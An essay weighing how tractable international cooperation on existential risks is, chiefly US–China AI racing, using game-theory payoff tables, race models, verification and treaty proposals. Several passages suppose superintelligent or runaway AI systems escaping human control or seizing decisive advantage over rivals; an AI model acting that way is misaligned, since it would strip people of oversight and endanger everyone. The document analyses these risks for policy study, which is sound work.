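# Judging the tractability of international cooperation on existential risks

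## What it means to call international cooperation tractable

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A virus or an AI system that escapes control in one country can harm people in all the others, so many who study these risks want more international cooperation. Such cooperation means that states adjust their conduct to one another by agreement, through anything from a hotline between two capitals to a binding treaty. A problem is *tractable* to the extent that increasing the resources spent on it by a given proportion, such as doubling them, would solve a good part of it. If cooperation is not very tractable, additional money may be better spent elsewhere, even if cooperation is extremely important.

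A short exchange from April 2021 shows the difficulty. In *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two existential risks*, Jeff Ohl (2021) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited time and money, to put more into cooperation on AI and engineered pandemics. He thought political advocacy was the best way to get it. As a thought experiment, he imagined spending $1 billion on an awareness campaign the size of all the advertising in a Super Bowl, which would tell nearly 100 million people about the danger of an AI race between the United States and China.

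A commenter under Ohl's post agreed with the aim and said people in this circle were already keen on cooperation. The difficulty, the commenter wrote, was that "it's hard to know what would actually be effective for reducing x-risk", as opposed to producing more papers on how desirable cooperation is. The commenter linked to some concrete ideas about AI but was unsure how valuable or tractable they would look on inspection. Someone replied that public awareness might help. In the last comment, a third person mentioned that a colleague at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was investigating the topic.

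The complaint is slightly unfair to Ohl, whose post does contain specifics. He wanted screening software on machines that synthesise DNA, a licensing system for DNA suppliers, and rules on publishing research that could help someone build dangerous AI. But these are mostly terms for a future agreement, and the commenter was asking how anybody could bring that agreement about. For that, Ohl suggested advocacy, policy careers and research into enforcement, with little evidence that any of them would work.

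### Why states do too little

Economists usually explain the shortage of cooperation with the concept of a public good, something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A global public good has these properties worldwide, and a lower risk of extinction is about as pure an example as there is. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, concluded that individual nations will therefore tend to underinvest in preventing such disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same point about markets in his original article on existential risks, which a participant quotes in the online discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*.

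In Ohl's example, polluting earns a country $10 billion and costs every other country $5 billion. If 192 other countries pollute, a country that joins them ends up at 10 − (5 × 192) = −$950 billion, and one that abstains ends up at −$960 billion. Abstaining costs $10 billion whatever the others do, so every country pollutes and ends up $950 billion worse off than if none had. Caution with AI or dangerous pathogens can have the same structure, since a careful state bears the whole burden of its caution but gets only a fraction of the benefit. Ohl warns that the model is crude. It assumes that the players cannot talk, meet only once and know the outcomes for certain, whereas governments talk constantly and meet repeatedly.

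The shortage is worse because most of the people who would gain from humanity's survival do not exist yet, so they neither pay taxes nor vote. In a lecture on 21 May 2026, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh cited both intergenerational externalities and global public goods as reasons why markets and governments underinvest.

All this is a good argument that more cooperation would be valuable, but a much weaker one for spending money to promote it, because the incentives that make cooperation scarce also make it hard to increase.

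### The question before and after Ohl

Brian Tomasik had asked about the cost-effectiveness of peace efforts more than seven years earlier, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He guessed that governments might well be the first to build AI with general, human-like abilities, because no powerful military would leave such a technology in private hands indefinitely. That has not happened so far, and the model that alarmed Washington and Beijing in spring 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. If governments did build it first, hostility between them would raise the danger, because a government that fears losing a race is more willing to skimp on safety and more inclined to treat AI as a weapon.

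Bostrom argued that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik pointed out that they would not share what they learned about making it more powerful either, so rivalry might slow AI development as well as make it less safe. He could not tell which effect was larger.

He gave considerations for and against funding peace efforts but did not estimate whether they were worth the money. Many people want world peace, so a newcomer should not expect to find cheap opportunities that everyone else has missed. However, nuclear nonproliferation seemed underfunded even compared with anti-poverty charities. He suspected that technical research on AI safety had higher expected value. He also quoted Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms control agreement had held back a technology that the United States wanted and could develop at the time. If Greenwood was right,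 governments can sign agreements that change very little, and helping to get such agreements signed would achieve very little.

A friend had raised another worry with Tomasik, that talk of an AI arms race might start one. The philosopher David Chalmers had reported a discussion at the West Point military academy in which cadets and staff expected that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Tomasik felt that talking was not too risky, since films had already spread the basic idea and governments cannot design checks on a technology they have not thought about. Still, he kept open the option of promoting cooperation without explaining why. Presidents now discuss the subject at summits, so it can no longer be kept secret, but his underlying point that trying to bring about cooperation can itself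 do harm applies to any campaign.

By January 2021 Jenny Xiao, then a doctoral student in international relations, had published *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* on the forum Ohl used. It explains why the problem is harder than the pollution example suggests. Realist scholars hold that states compare their gains with those of their rivals, so a deal that benefits both sides can fail because it benefits one of them more. Each side also has a reason to cheat. Scholars of a rival school, neoliberal institutionalism, reply that states which deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, for example by answering a broken arms promise with tariffs. Xiao advised looking for policies that reduce states' economic and military strength as little as possible. This advice at least helps to sort proposals, which a general call for cooperation does not.

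Ohl's post followed in April, and in it he listed the most likely ways he might be wrong. Governments might cooperate without extra advocacy, or the necessary monitoring might be impossible or might seriously harm civil liberties.

Later papers have met the commenter's request unevenly. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* says that a main priority now is to develop and test ways of monitoring the use of compute (the processing power, mainly specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems). It also gives a figure of about eight full-time people a year, with a range of four to twelve, for work on international safety agreements across the AI governance community, and describes the whole discussion as tentative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by contrast, calls international cooperation essential to developing AI without unacceptable risk, but does not cover how likely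 that cooperation is or what policy steps would lead to it. Although a paper can reasonably limit its scope in this way, this one is still the kind the commenter had in mind four years earlier.

### Goals, intermediate goals and interventions

Part of the trouble in 2021 was that Ohl and the commenter were talking about different levels of aim. For a late 2022 survey of people who work on AI governance, the think tank Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as one "more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal" (such as reducing the existential risk from AI accidents), but less so than a particular intervention. Its examples from global health and development were cheaper malaria vaccines and better literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. An intervention is then a particular thing that an identifiable actor can do or fund.

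One high-level goal could be less dangerous AI racing between the United States and China. An intermediate goal under it could be a channel through which the two governments tell each other about AI incidents. They agreed in September 2026 to set one up and to hold a wider dialogue, which was due to meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would still need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents, that the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and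 that somebody would probably have to assign technical staff. An intervention could be a grant that pays American and Chinese engineers to meet as a working group and draft that threshold.

Only the last level is specific enough for its cost to be estimated. It also shows that the proposal could fail in two separate ways. The working group might write an excellent draft that neither government adopts. Or both governments might adopt it and keep racing as before, because an incident channel more directly addresses a different danger, that one side mistakes a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. A proposal can be strong on one of these points and hopeless on the other, but a call for "more cooperation" is too vague to judge on either.

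### Desirable, feasible, likely anyway, tractable

People who praise a proposal for cooperation may mean any of four things. They may mean that it is desirable, meaning the world would be safer with it. They may mean that it is politically feasible, meaning the governments whose consent it needs could be brought to agree and comply. They may expect it to happen whatever anyone else does. Or they may mean that it is tractable for an extra contributor, meaning one more funder or researcher would make a difference. Events between the United States and China provide an example of each.

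Many people who worry about AI would welcome an enforceable agreement between the two countries to limit dangerous development. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Such an agreement may be highly desirable, but one more advocate for it may achieve nothing for years.

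Cooperation is also often feasible without having much demonstrated benefit. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have yet to settle which operations count as major. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi the same day, again without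 details. The two leaders can evidently agree on aims, and it probably helped that these aims, as announced, commit neither side to anything the other could check. They are therefore poor evidence that the governments would accept terms that required them to give something up.

The revival of official talks is an example of cooperation that was likely to happen anyway. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China and found little interest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), shared alarm at Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, changed minds, and by May 2026 officials were exploring an emergency channel of their own accord. A donor who had paid that spring for a campaign to get the two governments talking about AI could have seen its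 goal met even though the campaign contributed nothing. What matters to a donor is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with an effort and what would have happened without it. The alarm left the channel's threshold and staffing undecided, so the working group could still have something to add even though the campaign did not.

The best candidates for an extra contributor who may have mattered come from track II dialogue, meaning talks between experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, describes how American officials used such meetings after direct military talks between the two countries broke off in 2022. They tried out ideas about the level and topics of renewed contact, then took the results into formal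 negotiations. The informal talks were useful because official relations were so bad.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general, makes the bolder claim there that years of quiet track II work alone made possible the leaders' 2024 understanding that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. His claim needs some discounting because he took part in these dialogues, and because Sullivan, writing in the Los Angeles Times, describes the same accord as a product of official diplomacy. Beran's story is more persuasive because she explains the mechanism and saw it from inside the government, although she is about to lead an organisation that runs such talks. Even if both are right, they only show what past dialogues achieved. By September 2026 KPBS was describing a busy network of track II meetings on AI, and one more meeting may add much less than the early ones did.

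### The questions to answer

Someone deciding whether to fund the working group, or anything like it, has to answer these questions. If the answer to an early one is bad enough, the later ones may not matter.

1. Would more cooperation on this risk lower it, or could it do nothing, or harm?
2. Has anyone turned the call for cooperation into a policy, with named parties and stated duties?
3. Could the parties check that the others comply, and respond if they do not?
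4. How did comparable agreements fare in the past, and how comparable are they really?
5. Would the governments whose consent is indispensable agree, and keep to the terms once these begin to cost them something?
6. What can an outside funder, researcher or advocate change that governments would not do by themselves?
7. With rough numbers on all of this, does the effort look better than other uses of the same money and people?

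## Whether more cooperation would reduce the risk

More cooperation lowers a risk only if a lack of cooperation helps keep the risk high, and this varies a good deal between risks. Economists who study public goods compare risks by how different countries' efforts combine to determine the protection everyone gets.

### Weakest links and best shots

In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the party that does least. Smallpox was a weakest-link problem because, as long as the virus circulated in a single country, every other country had to keep vaccinating, however well it had controlled the disease at home. In a best-shot problem, the outcome depends on the party that does most. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, one rich country with a good enough rocket could push it off course and save everybody, including countries that had contributed nothing. That country would have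 good reason to act alone. A treaty might divide the cost more fairly, but funding the rocket would do more to lower the risk.

Ohl bases his case for cooperation on the claim that AI and engineered pandemics are both close to the weakest-link pattern. He argues that a single superintelligent system with the wrong goals may be enough to ruin things for everyone, because it could stop any rival project capable of opposing it. The developer who cares least about safety then sets the level of danger for all. Ohl also expects lethal, fast-spreading viruses to become easier for people with little money or training to make, and a virus released in one country could easily spread to the rest.

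The argument about pandemics holds up better than the one about AI. Ohl concedes that his AI argument also works in reverse, since a first superintelligence with good goals could halt the dangerous projects. Anyone confident that a careful project will win should therefore treat AI as a best-shot problem and fund that project's safety research. In 2021 Ohl read Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, as leaning this way. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper against racing to superintelligence, reports that two years later Yudkowsky was calling for a moratorium that states would enforce by bombing rogue data centres if necessary. That position clearly treats AI as a weakest-link problem.

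Whether cooperation would reduce the risk also depends on how many parties must take part. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states with AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build the first superintelligence, which means the United States with its allies and perhaps China. Two governments could manage such a risk between them. Dangerous pathogens require rules in almost every country, and regulators who can enforce them on individual laboratories. AI may come to need similarly broad rules as better algorithms reduce the computing power required for a given capability, so an agreement between the United States and China might cover the problem for only some years.

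Ohl has doubts about advocacy and monitoring, and he also allows that a technical fix might be enough. He imagines a device that makes a vaccine for any virus within seconds of touching an infected person's saliva. If every home had one, an outbreak would be nearly harmless and a pandemic treaty would add little.

The technical question probably deserves more weight than he gives it, because it affects what an agreement is worth even if everybody signs. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a promise to follow the best available safety practice will not help much, and only an agreement to delay or forgo building one would help. If good precautions cause little delay, even rivals in a hurry will take them, since no government wants to lose control of its own AI. Agreements on safety practice matter most between these two cases, when precautions work but slow developers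 enough that those who take them may lose to a rival.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their work on a dangerous technology or to race. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

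A does best to do whatever B does. If both hold back, A gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by racing, and if both race, A gets 2 instead of 0. Usually, though, A isn't sure what B will do. Let *p* be the probability that B holds back. On average, holding back then gives A 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, although it would much prefer that both held back. If the other government reasons in the same way, each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

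If the payoff for racing against a restrainer rises from 3 to 5, racing gives A an average of 2 + 3*p*. Restraint does at least as well only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which requires *p* to be at least 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, A races whatever it believes about B. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, like Ohl's example of the polluting countries.

In the assurance game, A lacks a reason to believe that B will hold back. Inspections, advance notice of large projects and patient talks between experts can all provide one without threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, such reassurance is useless by itself because A wants to race even if it trusts B completely. Policy there has to change the payoffs, through sanctions on those who race, rewards for those who don't, or a credible threat to start racing again.

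Verification can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if it is quick. Suppose A cheats, and B finds out after a fraction *f* of the period and begins to race as well. A gets 5 for the first part and 2 for the rest, or 2 + 3*f* in all. If *f* is below 2/3, this is less than the 4 A would get from honest restraint, so A does better not to cheat. But this works only if the race is still undecided when B finds out. If the first to reach some breakthrough wins for good, A only has to hide its cheating until then.

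### Which game AI development resembles

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could work without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. More safety makes a team slower. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team that wins safely gets 1, a team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, and a disaster gives everyone 0. Teams do not care who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

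A simple calculation shows why a leading team might limit its safety to stay ahead. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − 0.3, which is also roughly the payoff it can then expect. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is above 0.3/*e*. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader who wants to stay ahead cannot go above 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises that limit to 0.6. People who want to reduce hostility and people who want to widen the American lead can therefore both find support in this model.

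According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other. This complicates proposals that rely on openness, because an inspector checking whether a rival's data centre is keeping to an agreement may well also learn how far ahead the rival is. However, the paper's model does not include agreements, so it describes how rivals behave without cooperation and cannot show whether cooperation would work.

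Katzke and Futerman grant two premises of the argument for racing to build superintelligence: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and want above all to survive. They argue that a rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional strikes that it hopes to keep limited. If the project survives, its builders must control a system that can by assumption defeat any army, and rapid progress will have left little time to develop ways of controlling it. If they do control it, the few people in charge will have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. A state that understood all this would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only because it expected the other side to.

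*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by changing one payoff at a time. The table shows those steps, together with the invented example and the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use. The last column applies the calculation from the previous section and does not come from either paper.

| Version of the game | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Restraint pays if the other restrains with probability |
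|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 or more |
| *Against racing to AGI*: the view it opposes | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never |
| The same, with the dangers of a race counted | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never |
| The same, with doubts that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never strictly better |
| The same, with the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 or more |
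| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 or more |

*Against racing to AGI* warns that only the order of its numbers means much, so the thresholds are illustrations, but the steps still show what the conclusion depends on. Counting the dangers of a race does not get the two states out of the prisoner's dilemma, and doubting the prize only makes a state indifferent between racing and restraint when it is certain that the other will restrain. The dilemma becomes an assurance game when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. The paper justifies this change by claiming that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks, but it gives readers who doubt that cooperation would work no reason to accept the 5.

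Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state races to build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. Warning it that humanity might die would not change the decision, since the 10% already includes that risk. An agreement could change the decision by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10%. But by the same reasoning, a government that trusted its engineers enough to put its own risk at 1% would need to be 99% sure of Chinese restraint, and few inspection systems could provide that certainty.

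The premise of a decisive advantage is also doubtful. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a state might need to be many steps ahead to dominate a rival, and that the rival could prevent this by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. That makes racing less attractive, but it also weakens the case that racing is suicidal, because nobody would risk a war to stop a merely useful technology. The race then looks more like ordinary industrial competition with some danger to bystanders, as with the polluting countries. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They make their case only for projects aimed at superintelligence, where it is much more convincing than it would be for "the AI race" as a whole.

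Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, so one unconvinced government is enough to cause a race. If Beijing sees a trust dilemma but Washington thinks warnings about losing control are exaggerated, Washington will race regardless, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. This is a reason to value work that helps both governments reach a similar view of the danger, even though such work looks much less like cooperation than a treaty does.

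*Against racing to AGI* argued in July 2025 that no race to human-level AI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. If that was right, a state that began to race might create the rival it feared. Tomasik's friend had a similar worry about talk of a race. But the judgement is more than a year old, and the paper notes that the American government had just put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan.

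There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such contests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. In exploratory analysis, players tended to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so (with nearly double the odds in one analysis) and when they had fallen behind.

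We would expect people to copy their rivals in this way in an assurance game, but players also retaliate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment cannot show which game they were playing. The setbacks also affected only the winnings of the player who took the risks, whereas a government's accident could kill people everywhere. Still, the finding about falling behind is a warning to anyone who plans to make AI safer by getting far ahead of a rival.

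### The case for keeping a lead

Many people in Washington would say this is the right plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever had it complete dominance over those who did not, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Supporters of the plan argue that if somebody is going to have that power, it should be a democracy. A lead may also be good for safety. A country two years ahead can use one of them for precautions and still win, whereas a country one month ahead has almost no time for any. The two-team calculation supports this, since the leader's safety rose in proportion to its lead. Researchers also need advanced systems to learn how to control them, so slowing AI down might slow safety research.

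*Against racing to AGI* answers the last point well. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Other protections depend on legislation and diplomacy, which take time that faster chips do not provide.

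Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead will not last if rivals can steal the leader's research. If rivals cannot steal it, they will see a decisive advantage coming and may attack to prevent it. The leader avoids this danger only when the race is so close that the rival expects to win, and then there is no margin left for precautions. This argument is persuasive against a crash programme that openly seeks military dominance, but less so against a country that simply has better chips and companies. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that keeping a general technological advantage need not include a race to superintelligence. A state could keep its lead and still agree not to build the most dangerous systems.

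The leader in a technology race might even trade part of its lead for an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Cash would not work as well. A laggard could take a lump sum and race anyway, and it would know that instalments would stop once it had fallen too far behind to be a threat. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Such deals can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

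Stafford and Trager find, however, that when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A rival that is far behind cannot compel the leader to make a deal. Extending the lead as far as possible could therefore prevent an agreement that would have made both sides safer. Nobody knows where the workable range begins and ends for real countries, because nobody has a good unit for measuring the gap.

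### When success could do harm

An agreement might fail to help, or it might make things worse. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether reaching a goal would lower the risk or raise it. Luke Muehlhauser described this problem in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an account of what Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety work, was supporting and why. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favouring development in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He also had no concrete list of intermediate goals that he was confident would help.

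He gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and the same 40% chance of success, its expected value halves to 20 units, at $50,000 each, even though it is still twice as likely to help as to harm. A few projects that backfire can therefore ruin a funder that is happy to see most of its projects achieve nothing.

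If a proposal would increase the risk, being easy to achieve makes it worse. This is why we should ask whether a proposal would help before asking whether it is tractable, and why Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, put much of its money into research on which goals were worth pursuing. The funder's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes the field at that time as so young that few interventions were obvious. More research may have settled some of the doubts since, but a proposal's supporters still have to show that they have answered the ones that apply to it.

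An agreement can backfire by making a careful state trust a careless or dishonest one, as happened when the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly went on making them. In the invented game, a state that believes its rival will restrain with probability 0.9 expects 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from racing, so it restrains. If the true probability is 0.3, restraint gives it an average of 1.2, when racing would have given it 2.3. The US–China incident channel could mislead in a milder way, if either government took silence on the line to mean that nothing had gone wrong. States can reduce this danger by trusting an agreement only as far as its checks justify. Katzke and Futerman add that these checks can be far from perfect if mutual restraint is much better than a race. Their point gives little reason to trust vague promises with no checks, which are the easiest kind to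 sign.

Muehlhauser's example about regulation illustrates a different danger, that only careful developers will restrain themselves. In a weakest-link problem, their restraint barely lowers the risk, because the outcome depends on the least careful developer. In a race, it could raise the risk if the most careful developer loses its lead. *Against racing to AGI* replies that restraint makes the other side less likely to race, and that an agreement would give careful developers an advantage if its penalties outweighed the burden of complying. The second argument is stronger, because there is little evidence that rivals return restraint, and a state that held back alone would be taking a large risk. Restraint that begins only when the other capable states also begin avoids most of this problem, though it takes longer to arrange.

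The most serious objection is that a body strong enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth would be strong enough to do many other things, and if a tyrant captured it, there might be no foreign government left to resist. Ohl acknowledges that the fewer governments there are, the greater the risk that a totalitarian one becomes permanent. Permanent totalitarian rule would itself be an existential catastrophe. The danger also grows with the number of people or groups able to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom has imagined a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Preventing disaster there would require close surveillance of almost everyone, and whoever ran it would have extraordinary power.

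Ohl replies that states can cooperate and remain sovereign, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This is fair for most proposals, since having inspectors count chips in large data centres does not create a world government. Katzke and Futerman offer a stronger reply, that racing concentrates power too. They argue that the winner of a race would have built its superintelligence quickly and in secret, under the control of a company, a project leader or part of the security services, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A sensible comparison should therefore count some danger of tyranny from both racing and cooperation. But their argument also weakens the case for one proposed form of cooperation, a single international project to build superintelligence, because the few people in charge of it would have much the same power as the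 winner of a race. An agreement not to build superintelligence for now would create much less power for anyone to capture.

Last, an agreement could lock in the wrong rules. This worry rests more on conjecture than evidence, but it is plausible. Negotiators might define a dangerous project by the size of its data centre, because large buildings are easy to see. If better algorithms then let developers do the same work with far less hardware, as *Against racing to AGI* predicts they eventually will, the treaty would keep constraining large projects while the dangerous work moved to smaller ones. A scheduled review could update the threshold, but it would also give every party a regular opportunity to weaken the rules or leave. The seriousness of this problem depends on the treaty's terms for measurement, amendment and withdrawal, which a general call for cooperation does not specify.

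## From a call for cooperation to a specific policy

Nobody can tell whether an agreement would lock in the wrong rules, or what it would cost, until somebody has written the rules down. Many proposals for cooperation never get that far. Seven questions help to show how specific a proposal is:

- Which states, companies or agencies would it bind?
- What would they have to do, or stop doing?
- At what threshold would the duty begin?
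- What legal form would it take, such as a treaty, a national law or a voluntary code?
- Who would check that the parties comply?
- What would happen to a party that broke the rules?
- Who would take the first step?

Ohl wants orders for synthetic DNA to be screened. The sentence "countries should work together to keep dangerous DNA out of the wrong hands" leaves almost all of the questions open. Here is a specific version, with invented details. Under a treaty, each member state makes it a crime to sell a DNA strand longer than 50 bases unless the seller has confirmed who the buyer is and compared the sequence with an agreed list of pathogens. National regulators place fake orders to see whether sellers catch them. A seller that fails loses its licence, and members stop buying from any country that does not enforce the rule. Britain passes its law first and invites others to join.

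Experts could do little with the original sentence except agree with it. Now a biologist can object that a determined buyer could order shorter strands and join them, a manufacturer can estimate what the checks would cost, and a diplomat can guess which governments would refuse.

### Why specific proposals were scarce

In 2021, both Ohl's commenter and funders had trouble finding proposals of this kind. Muehlhauser explained that year that Open Philanthropy could not fund work on AI governance as fast as it wanted because it had few people to fund. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, and that few of them had the skills for AI policy.

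Open Philanthropy could instead have paid people with other motives to pursue particular intermediate goals, but Muehlhauser was unsure which goals would help. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement, even on whether faster AI progress made an existential catastrophe more or less likely. He also struggled to define research projects that would settle the matter if he hired researchers who did not themselves think in terms of the long-term future.

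These three bottlenecks were hard to clear one at a time. Too few people understood the question to answer it quickly, and without an answer, funders could not tell anyone else what to work on.

Muehlhauser warned that several people, himself included, had already tried to gain more clarity without much success. This surprised one reader, who had seen little sign of basic steps such as listing the plausible goals. Rethink Priorities took roughly that step in its late 2022 survey, which Open Philanthropy commissioned and which covered 53 possible intermediate goals. Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it had reason to think knew the field, and 107 replied.

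Such a survey can show which goals informed people favoured in 2022. It is weaker evidence that they were right, since many of them had probably read the same papers and talked to one another. Rethink Priorities asks readers to follow its rules on sharing the results. This caution is understandable because a careless proposal in this field can do harm, but it makes the favoured goals harder for outsiders to criticise.

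In 2023 Muehlhauser published twelve policy ideas for the United States that he tentatively thought would reduce the risk. Under the hardware proposals, the government would track advanced chips, license large clusters of them, require security features on the chips and make sure that someone could shut a cluster down quickly. Developers of the most capable models would need a licence, tighter security and independent testing, and the government would control exports of the models. He also proposed requiring developers to report certain incidents, clarifying liability for harm, publicly funding safety and security research, and creating an antitrust exemption so that companies could work together on safety.

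This was clear progress in two years. Some of the ideas had a rough threshold, such as models trained with as much compute as $1 billion could then buy. But Muehlhauser cautioned that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to implement immediately, and that closer study might show some to be harmful. They were also policies for one country. They matter for international cooperation mainly because a government that does not know where its own chips are, or what has gone wrong at its own companies, has little to offer another government in an agreement.

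Treaty drafting was slow too. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, noted that few people had attempted concrete proposals despite widespread interest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offered a much longer draft with a commentary on each article. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it.

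### Calls that many people can sign

Public statements are at the other end of the scale. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The statement even includes conditions for lifting the ban, which are strong public support and, as quoted by Scher and colleagues, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

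The statement does not specify who would declare that such a consensus exists, which governments would impose the ban, or at what point an ordinary AI project becomes an attempt at superintelligence. A company could sign in good faith and immediately start training its next model, on the grounds that this model would not be superintelligent. "Prohibit superintelligence" is worded as a policy, but it describes only the outcome that the signatories want.

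The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross. It specifies who should act and by when, but leaves governments to decide where the limits should be.

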